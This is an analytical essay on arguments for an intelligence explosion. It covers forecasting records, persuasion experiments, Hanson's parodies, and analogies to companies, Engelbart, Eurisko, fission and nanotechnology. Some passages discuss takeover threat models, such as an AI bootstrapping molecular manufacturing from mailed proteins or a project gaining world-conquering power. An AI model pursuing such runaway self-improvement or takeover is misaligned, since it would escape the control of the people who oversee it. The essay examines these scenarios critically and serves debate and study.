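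A commenter on the institute's post suggested that the concerned group relied on such arguments because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, whereas a sceptic can point to the past. Another replied that an argument that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is probably not good enough. How much weight that reply deserves depends on how good those people's record is on AI.

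### Surprises and changes of mind

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI made on four tests, and specialists had given 24.6%. For AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%, respectively.

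This weakens the case for deferring to superforecasters about AI, but across all subjects the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Specialists overestimated both progress in removing carbon dioxide from the air and the fall in the cost of clean hydrogen by more than superforecasters did. Their readiness to expect technological change made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Accuracy on the answered questions was also unrelated to views of long-term risk, so the concerned participants cannot claim that the results support their estimates of catastrophe.

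The institute has surveyed a new panel since 2025, and AI has kept surprising its members. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter noted that that score meant solving only five of 15 problems, so a few lucky successes could have raised it substantially.

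AI's progress in mathematics was a bigger surprise. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the seven. Todd, who had argued for fast progress, had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

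Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two tests and fairly close on two more. On a fifth, which tested cybersecurity skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Judging by the reasons they gave, some forecasters appear to have noticed how hard the test was but not extended the existing trend.

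The panel also shows how far such surprises change people's minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the summer of 2025 with those from the following spring. Panellists rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is the technology of a decade, level 8 of a century and level 9 of a millennium. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed.

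Superforecasters changed their answers most, which is what we would expect if they respond more readily to results than to theory. But they had also started lower than the experts, and during those nine months they could read new arguments as well as new test scores. About three-quarters of the panellists stayed within one level of their first answer.

Changes of mind can also reverse. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks published forecasts of when artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, will arrive. Forecasters moved their estimates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The basic argument for an intelligence explosion stayed the same throughout, so the shifts had another cause, probably the latest models.

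### Trying arguments on the public

Forecasters who spend 80 hours on a question are unusual readers. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, including 500 in the main poll. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, then gave a new estimate. One of the arguments was a control, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to making music.

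In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control, including one about speed, raised estimates most. Arguments about AI as a rival species or a new kind of agent came next, and an appeal to expert opinion was least effective.

The argument from expert opinion failed to persuade people, which is surprising given how often campaigners rely on it. One reader offered a plausible explanation. People read that experts gave extinction a chance of about 5%, but their own estimates beforehand averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. Anyone who started above 5% could reasonably take the experts' figure as a reason to worry less, so the poll doesn't show that people ignore experts.

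The ranking is unreliable because only about 45 people read each argument. The control was also rated third most compelling, although it gave no reason to expect a catastrophe. People may have been rating whether its claim about music was true or well put. A high rating did not show that an argument had changed their estimate of the danger.

The first, much smaller poll gave a clearer result. It printed counterarguments below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. Whether readers see a reply may matter more than which argument they see, so a singularity argument that looks persuasive in a book could fail in a debate.

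People can also reject a demand without rejecting the argument behind it. In an earlier survey, 59% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that opponents' most common reason was that other problems, particularly climate change, mattered more. Someone could believe this and still think an intelligence explosion quite likely.

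### Underestimating exponential growth

People can agree about what AI will do soon and still expect very different things a few years later. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the length of software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median answers of experts, superforecasters and the public all lay between 3 and 3.5 hours. But their median forecasts for when AI would manage eight-hour tasks were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

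The public may expect a later date in part because people are bad at imagining exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people exponentially growing series, as numbers and as graphs, and asked them to continue each one by intuition. Often about two-thirds of them gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

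Joris Lammers and two colleagues had more success with a real example. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), they found that Americans tended to imagine the virus spreading at a steady pace. Telling people to avoid this mistake made them expect faster growth and increased their support for social distancing. Correcting the mistake can therefore change what people want done, at least when the growth is already visible.

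This bias could make readers dismiss a sound singularity argument. In the earlier example, machines that improve by 10% per generation reach about 107 times the starting level after 49 generations. A reader who adds the gains instead of compounding them would expect only about six times the starting level. Todd describes making a similar mistake when he did not fully appreciate that, on the curve AI was following, a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% was as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

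But knowing about the bias can also lead people to overestimate growth. If each gain is half the one before, the machines in that example never get more than about 21% above the start, and a reader who expects compounding will overestimate the result by a factor of almost 90. Wagenaar and Sagaria designed their series to be exponential, so their experiment could not show how well people judge whether growth will continue. Von Foerster's readers could have calculated his curve correctly and still greatly overestimated the population in 2026.

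The bias also does not fully explain the forecasting record. The same forecasters underestimated AI and overestimated climate technology, so they did not always expect too little change. The institute found that simply extending current trends was more accurate than the individual forecasters, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. This result supports starting from the trend when forecasting a few years ahead, but gives little support for extending it to infinity.

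### Claims about persuasion that need testing

Writers on both sides often explain why singularity arguments persuade people, but the evidence for their explanations varies widely.

| Claim | Basis for it |
|---|---|
| Extra detail makes a forecast seem likelier | Experiments, including one on professional forecasters, but about diplomacy rather than AI |
| Fear of death makes people expect AI in time to save them | A check of 95 dated predictions, which did not show the expected pattern |
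| An exact date makes a forecast convincing | A historian's judgement about one famous paper, mainly about why people remember it |
| "Explosion" alarms people more than "boom" would | The associations of the words |
| Religious ideas make people expect an intelligence explosion | Similarities between texts, without a comparison of believers and non-believers |

Personal experience is another common source of claims about what persuades people. Wilson, who has tried to convince friends and family that AI could be catastrophic, often heard that people always fear new technology and the disaster never comes. This gives a useful impression of what one person's acquaintances say, but it can't show whether they doubt the risk for that reason or say so only to end the conversation politely.

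Several of these claims would be easy to test. A researcher could randomly assign people to read Good's paragraph with or without the word "unquestionably", or with "boom" in place of "explosion", and ask how likely they thought the outcome was. Neither change adds evidence, so any difference between the groups would measure the rhetorical force of the wording. If people's estimates typically varied by about 25 percentage points, the researcher would need roughly 1,100 readers per version for a good chance of detecting a three-point difference.

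## Testing the argument by substituting another subject

A wording experiment can measure how persuasive an argument is, but not whether it is good. One way to check is the **substitution test**, which keeps the argument's form but changes its subject. If the new version leads from equally believable premises to an absurd conclusion, something is wrong with the original too.

In a crude version of Good's argument, intelligence helps to make intelligent machines, so a more intelligent machine will make a still more intelligent one, and intelligence will explode. Blacksmiths use hammers to make hammers, so by the same reasoning a better hammer will make a still better one, and the quality of hammers will explode. Nobody believes this, although a good hammer does help in making another. The argument about intelligence must therefore rely on an unstated assumption, perhaps that a lack of intelligence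 is the main obstacle to making intelligent machines. A lack of good hammers is only a small obstacle to making hammers.

Juthe (2008) explains in *Refutation by Parallel Argument* that this kind of comparison refutes an argument but not its conclusion. The hammer comparison is therefore no evidence that an intelligence explosion won't happen. Such a comparison may not reveal where the fault lies, but it can show that an argument that looks sound has an unstated premise that is false in at least one case. Anyone who wants to keep the original argument then has to state that premise and defend it for intelligence in particular.

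The test doesn't work if the new subject makes one of the stated premises false. For example, each person with measles infects several others, so an outbreak among unvaccinated people will grow. Replacing measles with broken legs gives an absurd conclusion, but only because broken legs aren't contagious, so the substitution doesn't reveal a flaw in the reasoning about measles.

People can also disagree about whether two arguments have the same form. The philosopher Trudy Govier finds the notion of form puzzlingly unclear. Pima Open's textbook *Module 5* adds that content matters more than form when an argument makes its conclusion only probable, as most singularity arguments do. Anyone who substitutes another subject therefore has to show that the two cases are alike in the ways that matter.

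Hanson quoted a warning by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that people would have nothing to offer superior machines, and replaced the machines in it with "descendants". The warning then described an ordinary conflict between generations, and controlling the machines' values sounded like brainwashing children. A reply in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* points out that one could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our descendant, with no reason to treat it like a child. The reply is fair, because children share most of their parents' basic motives and Hanson had not shown that machines would.

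### A theory of cities and a theory of betterness

Hanson's *Is The City-ularity Near?* (2010) starts from an estimate that the land around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002. The land is valuable mainly because people want to be near the other people there. Nobody understands very deeply why the city works, and much of its organisation dates from the age of horses and typewriters.

Hanson imagines that brilliant theorists discover a deep mathematical theory of cities. They design a far better city, people pay trillions to live in it, and the theorists spend the money on better theories and designs. Each improvement makes the city more attractive, which increases the gain from the next. Eventually the theorists build an unbeatable war machine and enslave everyone else. Hanson asks whether the most important cause in the world is therefore to make sure that friendly people find the theory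 first.

He answers that it isn't, because cities work well mostly by "getting lots of details right". New technology allows better designs, but no flash of insight will make one city suddenly far better than the rest. He thinks the same is true of minds, whose parts depend on one another as intricately as the citizens of a city do.

*The Betterness Explosion* (2011), which *Our Future* reprints, changes the subject again, this time to "betterness". Someone discovers a theory of betterness and uses it to improve their own health, wealth and work habits, which helps them improve the theory. Before long they can win any election, build a better weapon or conquer the world. This sounds silly because "better" means whatever we happen to want, and we have no reason to expect one theory to explain how to improve jokes, sleep and armies.

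Both parodies attack the premise that one insight can raise a single general quantity. In Hanson's view, calling something intelligent only means it does many mental tasks well, and making it more intelligent means improving a great many separate abilities.

*The Betterness Explosion* overstates the case, since jokes and armies have almost nothing in common, whereas all of a person's mental abilities at least use the same brain. Hanson allows an exception for someone too heavily drugged to think, since removing the drug improves many abilities at once. He treats this as removing artificial restrictions, but removing natural ones can have the same effect. The speed of nerve cells and the size of the skull limit every kind of human thought, and a machine need not share either limit.

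Cities do have feedback of the kind Hanson parodied. In *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* (2007), Luís Bettencourt and colleagues found that measures of wealth and innovation rise faster than a city's population. With their typical exponent of 1.2, a city with twice as many people produces about 15% more per person. In their growth equation, population can even become infinite at a finite date unless major innovations keep resetting the growth. Yet New York has not taken over the world, because crowding and housing costs hold it back and other cities copy its good ideas.

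In a 2014 post, also in *Our Future*, Hanson imagined people in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming and involved iron and coal. They might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it in the town square while everyone bowed. Real industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. This is a good reason to doubt that one project could suddenly outgrow everyone else, but industry still transformed the world. Even if intelligence also consists of thousands of details, machines could find them very quickly, and growth could still explode. Chalmers's proportionality thesis does not require any single great insight.

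### Companies that improve themselves

Companies already do some of what machines would do in the singularity argument. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post on LessWrong, observes that organisations have goals, outperform individuals at many tasks, and spend money on analysts, computers and AI research to become more capable. By the argument's logic, the explosion should therefore have happened already. Hanson and Hanania (2023) discuss the same comparison in *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, where Hanson describes firms as existing "superintelligences" that improve only slowly.

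Muehlhauser objected that no organisation is better than people at everything, and that its members' brains are still limited by the size of their skulls. The post answers that an organisation needs only the skills relevant to its goals, and that it can supplement its members' brains with warehouses of computers. The answer about skills is reasonable, since a machine could set off an intelligence explosion even if it couldn't compose music. The answer about computers is weaker, because until recently computers could not do the thinking that mattered most.

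AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* uses Bostrom's distinction between minds that are superior in speed, in quality, or collectively, through the combined work of many members. Companies come closest to the collective kind. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives examples of what this does and doesn't allow. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can each work on a part. But extra staff don't make anyone think faster, and if Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player.

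Arbital argues that companies have not undergone an intelligence explosion because nearly all of their intelligence lies in their employees' brains, which they cannot redesign. A company can change its procedures, but this often produces bureaucracy instead of better thinking. Arbital also notes that very few companies run internal prediction markets, where staff bet on how projects will turn out, perhaps because the results embarrass managers. This second obstacle is a lack of will to improve. When a company ignores a known way of improving its decisions, its slow progress is weak evidence of what a determined improver could do.

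The comparison therefore shows that defenders have to state their premise that the improver can redesign whatever does most of its thinking. An ordinary company can't do this, but an AI developer increasingly can, because its own products do part of its research. At Anthropic, AI led about a quarter of that work by August 2026. In 2017, a Go program from Google's DeepMind won all three games of a match against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, so DeepMind had built a stronger player than any person it could have hired. Ordinary companies are still a good counterexample to the claim that any clever system will improve at a runaway pace once it tries to improve itself, but the comparison fits AI developers less well every year.

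The same substitution works on arguments about danger. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* replaces AI with "corporation" in a common argument for catastrophe. Corporations pursue goals that differ from ours, seek power, and can do things no individual can, but few people expect them to end humanity. Defenders of the argument may reply that corporations consist of people who restrain them, or that corporations are not clever or coherent enough. AI Impacts accepts that such differences may exist, but says the original argument must then include them. This is useful because each difference becomes a claim about AI that people can check.

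### Engelbart's tools for making tools

In the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool. It chooses a set of tools useful for improving one another, improves them in secret, and emerges when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, only three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

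He thought the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In a 1962 paper, Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving complex problems, including how to build better computer tools. He wanted people, methods and machines to form one system, rather than "isolated clever tricks that help in particular situations" (quoted in slides by Nielsen, 2015). In 1968, his team showed about a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them.

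Engelbart had lost most of his funding by the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson pointed out that their tools had not made them radically productive, even at improving the tools. He doubted that seeing modern software would have helped them much, because good tools also depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He asked why improving its own tools should work for a small team of AI minds when it had not worked for a team with such a head start.

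Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He compared it to running an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, on itself. If the compiler becomes 20% faster, it has time to find a few more improvements, but these add only 4 percentage points, then 0.8, and the total never exceeds 25%. Each gain produces a further gain one-fifth as large. Yudkowsky calls this fraction *k*. It plays the same role as Burtsev's reproduction number R, and the loop dies out if it is below 1. *New report*, which announced Yudkowsky's 2013 paper on the subject, describes the question as one of "reinvestable returns on cognitive investments".

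Yudkowsky thought *k* was low for Engelbart because most of the work of writing and inventing happens in parts of the brain that no tool can reach. Cutting and pasting is much easier than retyping a page, but it doesn't help a writer think of good sentences. If Engelbart had overestimated tenfold how much of the effort went into dealing with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would have shrunk to 2%. A small team also gets most of its technology from outside. If it produces only 1% of the progress it relies on, a 50% gain in its productivity speeds up that progress by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky wrote that things would have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point.

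Hanson was unconvinced. He asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computers made an office worker only 10% more productive, and why only changes to the design of a mind should count as "recursive". Yudkowsky's percentages were guesses, made when he already knew the outcome, but his diagnosis fits the history of computer chips. The returns to chip research were so high that the loop would have been very strong if chips had been able to do the research themselves, but it was weak because people still had to do most of the thinking.

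But a program that can change its own methods may also stall. Yudkowsky's example is Eurisko, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat developed around 1980. Eurisko used rules of thumb to solve problems and other rules to invent new ones, and it could apply these rules to themselves. It designed fleets for a war game called Traveller and became champion, though it had never played a person before. Then it stopped finding useful improvements, even with Lenat helping to remove the bad ones.

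Yudkowsky and Lenat explained Eurisko's limits differently, but both explanations imply that a program needs more than the ability to rewrite itself. Yudkowsky blamed a lack of insight, the kind of abstract understanding that tells a person where to look. Lenat thought Eurisko knew too little about the world, and he then spent decades building Cyc, a huge store of everyday knowledge. Hanson found Lenat's explanation quite plausible, and it fits the view that intelligence is mostly a matter of detail.

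### Copying, speed and editable design

Putting these loops side by side shows what each could and could not improve.

| Loop | What improves | What stays much the same |
|---|---|---|
| Hammers | The tool | The smith |
| Cities | Buildings, transport and organisation | The minds of the planners |
| Companies | Procedures, staff and equipment | The brains of the employees |
| Engelbart's team | Computers and software | The brains of the researchers |
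| Eurisko | Its rules, including rules for making rules | Its small stock of knowledge |
| AI developers | The models that do part of the research | The human researchers and, in the short run, the chips |

Copying gives AI an advantage that no company has. A company can't make a thousand copies of a brilliant engineer, and new employees take years to train. Once a developer has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow and give all of them a skill that one learns. This makes a gain in ability much easier to use for further improvement. Arbital goes further and describes hypothetical copies that cooperate perfectly, which is harder to defend because copies can still duplicate one another's work and make the same mistakes.

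Speed is the advantage people mention most often, but it does the least to answer Hanson. If Yudkowsky's compiler ran a thousand times faster, it would reach its 25% limit sooner and still stop there. Speed shortens each round but doesn't make one improvement lead to a larger one. If the loop is already strong enough, speed greatly affects how much warning people would have.

**Editable design** is the difference most relevant to the failed loops. The economist Bryan Caplan noted on Econlib (2013) that clever people do not generally make themselves cleverer, and that even people who spend their lives studying intelligence don't. Readers gave two answers that are hard to reconcile. Some said that people do become more intelligent, by learning and using tools. Others said that people can't change how their brains work, whereas a machine could change its own code. If people have been increasing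 their intelligence all along, the lack of an intelligence explosion supports Caplan. The answer about code is stronger because it explains why his evidence might not apply to machines.

Being able to change a design is of little use if you don't know which changes would help. Hanson's city planners can't easily find out, because they would have to build a city and wait for people to move in. An AI developer can make a thousand small variants of a model, test them all and keep the best. Copying and editing make trial and error easy, so machines could improve thousands of details without a grand theory. Hanson may be right that minds improve detail by detail, but it doesn't follow that this must be slow, as he expects. His advice to improve gradually applies better to the largest models, where each full test is expensive and small experiments can mislead.

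### Is intelligence one thing?

Hanson wrote in 2014 that a system able to do a wide range of tasks well would probably need "thousands of good modules". Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Hanson argues that this would happen even if intelligence were made up of independent modules rather than being a single thing, because different tasks use some of the same modules. Suppose the mind has 100 modules of independent quality, and each task depends equally on 50 of them, chosen at random. Any two tasks will share about 25 modules, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5, even though there is no general ability to improve.

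AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, but that doesn't prove that a developer could find a single quantity and raise it to improve performance on all of them. A better test is whether one change to a model improves many abilities at once.

In 2019, Hanson supported a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler, who expected advanced AI to consist of many specialised services, such as translation, image recognition and speech recognition. Two AI safety researchers disagreed. Rohin Shah argued that a system that learns a whole task at once usually beats one that people have assembled from parts. Richard Ngo argued that many complex tasks do not divide neatly, and that services that need similar abilities would work better as one system. Hanson called it "a vast exaggeration" to conclude that much more capable systems would have little internal structure.

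Events have mostly favoured Shah and Ngo. Leading AI models now translate, write programs, solve mathematical problems and interpret images, and developers did not have to build a separate module for each. Training a larger model on more data tends to improve many of these abilities together. Lenat was right that a capable system needs a vast amount of detail, but general training gave models much of the everyday knowledge he had tried to enter by hand. Hanson's 2014 post suggested that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", which now looks far too slow.

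At least one insight has also had broad effects by itself. Hanson wrote that in nine years as an AI researcher he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference". In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design now used for text, images and speech. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the switch to transformers accounted for most of the gains in training efficiency they could explain between 2012 and 2023. The transformer's advantage grew with model size, so researchers working with small systems could easily have missed it.

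Hanson's premise still has some support. Epoch AI's tests on real work clearly separated two models that scored almost the same on a general index of ability, so a single number leaves out skills that matter. Much of the broad improvement has also come from using more chips, which an insight alone can't supply. Google published the transformer, so its rivals could use it too. That one architectural insight improved many abilities without giving one company control of the world, roughly as Hanson would have expected of a good idea about cities.

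General-purpose models have weakened the claim that people must improve each mental skill separately, but they have not shown that improvements compound. A great insight is a one-off gain unless it makes the next one easier to find. The transformer began to do this only years after its introduction, when models built on it became good enough to help with AI research.

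## Whether other technologies fit the same argument

Hanson chose cities and "betterness" because a runaway in either would be absurd. But people have seriously predicted runaways in several real technologies, and one of them happened. Four questions help to compare these technologies with AI research:

1. Does the technology's output go into making more of it?
2. How much does each cycle gain?
3. How long does a cycle take?
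4. What stops the process?

### Nuclear fission

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech and soon thought of a way to do it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two would release four, and so on, and a large enough lump would give off enormous energy. The reasoning was correct, but Szilard knew of no such element and spent years on the wrong ones. In 1939, just after chemists in Berlin had split uranium, physicists in Paris and New York finally found that it released enough neutrons.

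The first question has a clear answer for fission, because the neutrons that come out are the same kind of particle as the neutron that went in. The answer to the second is the **multiplication factor**, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Each split nucleus releases two or three neutrons, but some escape from the uranium and others are absorbed by nuclei without splitting them. The reaction dies out if the factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Burtsev's reproduction number R plays the same role for AI research.

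Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in a squash court by stacking layers of graphite bricks, many of them holding lumps of uranium. As the pile grew, a smaller share of its neutrons escaped, so the neutron multiplication factor rose. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how the team tracked this. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. The foil gave 42 counts a minute at 15 layers and 12,400 at 54.

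That is almost a 300-fold rise, but the pile still could not sustain a reaction. Below the threshold, each stray neutron starts a chain that dies out, though the chain can be long. In total, counting the first, it averages 2 neutrons if the multiplication factor is 0.5 and 100 if it is 0.99. Large and growing output is therefore poor evidence that a feedback loop sustains itself, and the same problem arises when AI research is judged by its pace.

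To find the threshold, the team divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the foil's activity. In theory this figure would fall to zero where the activity became infinite, and extending the curve put that point at about the 56th layer. Like von Foerster, Fermi was extrapolating to an infinity, but Fermi had a tested theory of why the curve should keep its shape and a new measurement every morning. The team added a 57th layer. On 2 December 1942 they pulled out the last strip of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, and the reaction grew by itself.

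*Hard Takeoff*, one of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts in his debate with Hanson, compares a nuclear pile to an AI system that suddenly gets much more computing power. Adding uranium can take a reaction past the threshold without changing how any neutron behaves, and extra computers might likewise start an intelligence explosion without any new insight. The pile shows that such a threshold can exist, but whether AI research has one within reach depends on how much each extra computer adds.

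With all the cadmium out, the multiplication factor was about 1.0006, so the reaction needed roughly 1,150 generations to double. Fermi says this took about a minute. He also gives a "relaxation time" of about two minutes. Physicists normally use that term for the time in which a quantity grows 2.7-fold, which would put the doubling time at 84 seconds. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official 1945 account, defines it as the doubling time, which may be where Yudkowsky's version gets its two minutes.

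The pile's power grew this slowly because of its long generation time. Most neutrons emerge the instant a nucleus splits, but a little under 1% come from the fragments seconds or even a minute later. These late neutrons raise the average generation time from about a thousandth of a second to under a tenth of a second. Without them the power would have doubled about every second, and people could hardly have controlled it by hand. The automatic safety rods stopped the first run when the pile was producing about half a watt.

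A bomb has no such brake. It uses fast neutrons, with a generation time of about a hundredth of a microsecond, and each nucleus that splits causes about two more to split. Some neutrons act sooner than others, so the number of neutrons grows about 2.7-fold in an average generation. Starting from one neutron, an explosion equal to 100,000 tons of TNT takes about 58 generations and releases 99.9% of its energy in the last seven.

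The energy also ends the reaction. As the uranium heats and expands, more neutrons escape, and the factor drops below 1. In *The Work on the Atomic Bomb*, a chapter of the official account, Smyth attributes almost all the project's technical difficulties to "the extraordinary brevity of this time interval". Designers surrounded the core with a heavy shell, partly because its inertia held the core together slightly longer. Even so, less than 2% of the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb split before the rest flew apart.

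Fission therefore supports only part of the singularity argument. It shows that feedback can turn a negligible cause into an enormous effect in less than a microsecond. But it lacks the improvement from one generation to the next that Good expected of machines, even though his word "explosion" got much of its persuasive force from fission. A neutron of the 58th generation is no better at splitting nuclei than the first one was. In terms of the growth law, p is 1 until the fuel expands, and then p falls.

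### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 another physicist, Edward Teller, raised the possibility of a much larger runaway reaction. A fission bomb would be hot enough to make light nuclei fuse. If it made nitrogen in the air fuse, the heat released might make nearby nitrogen fuse too, and the reaction could spread around the world. Teller's argument has the same form as Szilard's, with heat in place of neutrons.

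Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, soon concluded that this would not happen. Teller and two colleagues wrote out a full calculation in 1946. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a mass of hot air with the energy the air would lose, since the fire can spread only if the gain is larger than the loss. Hot electrons give off radiation, and air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating the next layer.

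Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that nuclei with enough energy would fuse whenever they collided, and that every fusion would release as much energy as the most worrying reaction they considered. Even with these assumptions, more energy would be lost than fusion released at every temperature. The losses fell below three times the energy released only at around 100 billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than a bomb, where a further effect would remove more energy.

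Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that physicists knew a nuclear weapon could not do this before the first test, in July 1945, and that Fermi was joking when he took bets on whether the test would wipe out all life on Earth. However, the full calculation dates from a year after the test, and the physicists who did it still called further work "highly desirable". In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the sea contains.

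Szilard and Teller both described loops that could exist. Physicists confirmed Szilard's by measuring its gain and ruled out Teller's by setting an upper limit on the gain. The upper limit is the more instructive way to test a frightening claim, because if even exaggerated assumptions fail to produce a runaway, errors in the data hardly matter. Nobody can set a comparable limit for AI research by showing that r, the returns to research, must be below 1.

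### Molecular nanotechnology

Eric Drexler, who much later proposed that advanced AI would consist of many services, first became known for the idea of **assemblers**, which he described in *Engines of Creation* (1986). These devices of molecular size would build objects, including more assemblers, by guiding molecules into place. Drexler imagined one that copied itself in a thousand seconds, as did each copy. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, "if the bottle of chemicals hadn't run dry long before".

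This passage answers all four questions, but two of the answers, the doubling and the thousand seconds, are assumptions. Its last clause matters most in deciding whether to be afraid. Drexler used "grey goo" for the case in which the bottle does not run dry, because the replicators have escaped and can feed on ordinary matter, including living things.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought this fear to a wider public in 2000 with *Why The Future Doesn't Need Us*. He wrote that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were "threatening to make humans an endangered species", and he grouped them largely because their products might replicate. But two things that replicate may have little else in common, since bacteria can double in twenty minutes and people take decades.

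Bacteria show that molecular machinery can copy itself quickly, but they are weaker evidence that engineers could build something similar. In *Total Nano Domination* (2008), Yudkowsky calls the example misleading because evolution builds self-replication into nearly everything alive, whether or not it is easy. A reader added that replication comes in degrees, since a device that copies itself in a tank at a fixed temperature, with every ingredient supplied, may be useless in a rainforest. The reader was over 90% sure that the first replicators would be this fragile.

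Yudkowsky was more interested in who would get ahead with nanotechnology than in grey goo. He argued that no country had ever turned a small lead in computing into a compounding one, because every computer maker depends on others for chips, electricity and much else, and can't improve what it buys. A group with advanced nanotechnology could build its own solar cells and take raw materials from its surroundings. The more of its supply chain the group ran itself, the more its improvements would build on one another.

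How much of an advantage a lead gives depends on the doubling time. If a group's output doubles every hour, being one day ahead means having about 17 million times as much as its rival. If output doubles every year, it means having about 0.2% more. One reader objected that if growth has a ceiling, the leader merely reaches it first. Another pointed out that this is true only if the leader does nothing to its rivals in the meantime.

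Hanson answered in two posts. In *Total Tech Wars*, he warned that people who treat a new technology as a winner-take-all fight may help bring that fight about, a danger that Conitzer's model of two competing developers also illustrates. In *Whither Manufacturing?*, he thought people imagined a nanotechnology factory as a home appliance because computers had moved from shared machines to desks. But production does not always become more local. A chemical plant's capacity grows with the volume of its tanks, while its cost grows roughly with their surface area. A plant with eight times the capacity therefore costs only about four times as much, so each unit costs about half as much to make.

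He also noted that manufacturers often don't know exactly how they achieve their quality, and that they pay skilled people because they can't automate what those people do. Fully automatic manufacturing might therefore have to wait for advanced AI. Yudkowsky accepted most of this, but thought a clever enough AI could start with a few proteins ordered by post, since ribosomes, the structures that make proteins in cells, are already fairly general molecular factories. Hanson replied that this assumed an extreme degree of intelligence in a machine a week old. By then the argument relied little on nanotechnology, because if the runaway happens only when a superintelligence designs it, the prediction can be no stronger than the case for the superintelligence.

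Drexler had already revised his own picture. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix proposed small factories with fixed machinery. These could make parts for more factories, but only with special chemicals, power and instructions from outside. The number of factories could still grow exponentially, but people could stop the growth by withholding these supplies. Drexler and Phoenix argued that a replicator able to function in the wild would be difficult to make and of no use to a manufacturer, so they did not expect anyone to build one by accident, though somebody might on purpose. Drexler also said he regretted the phrase "grey goo".

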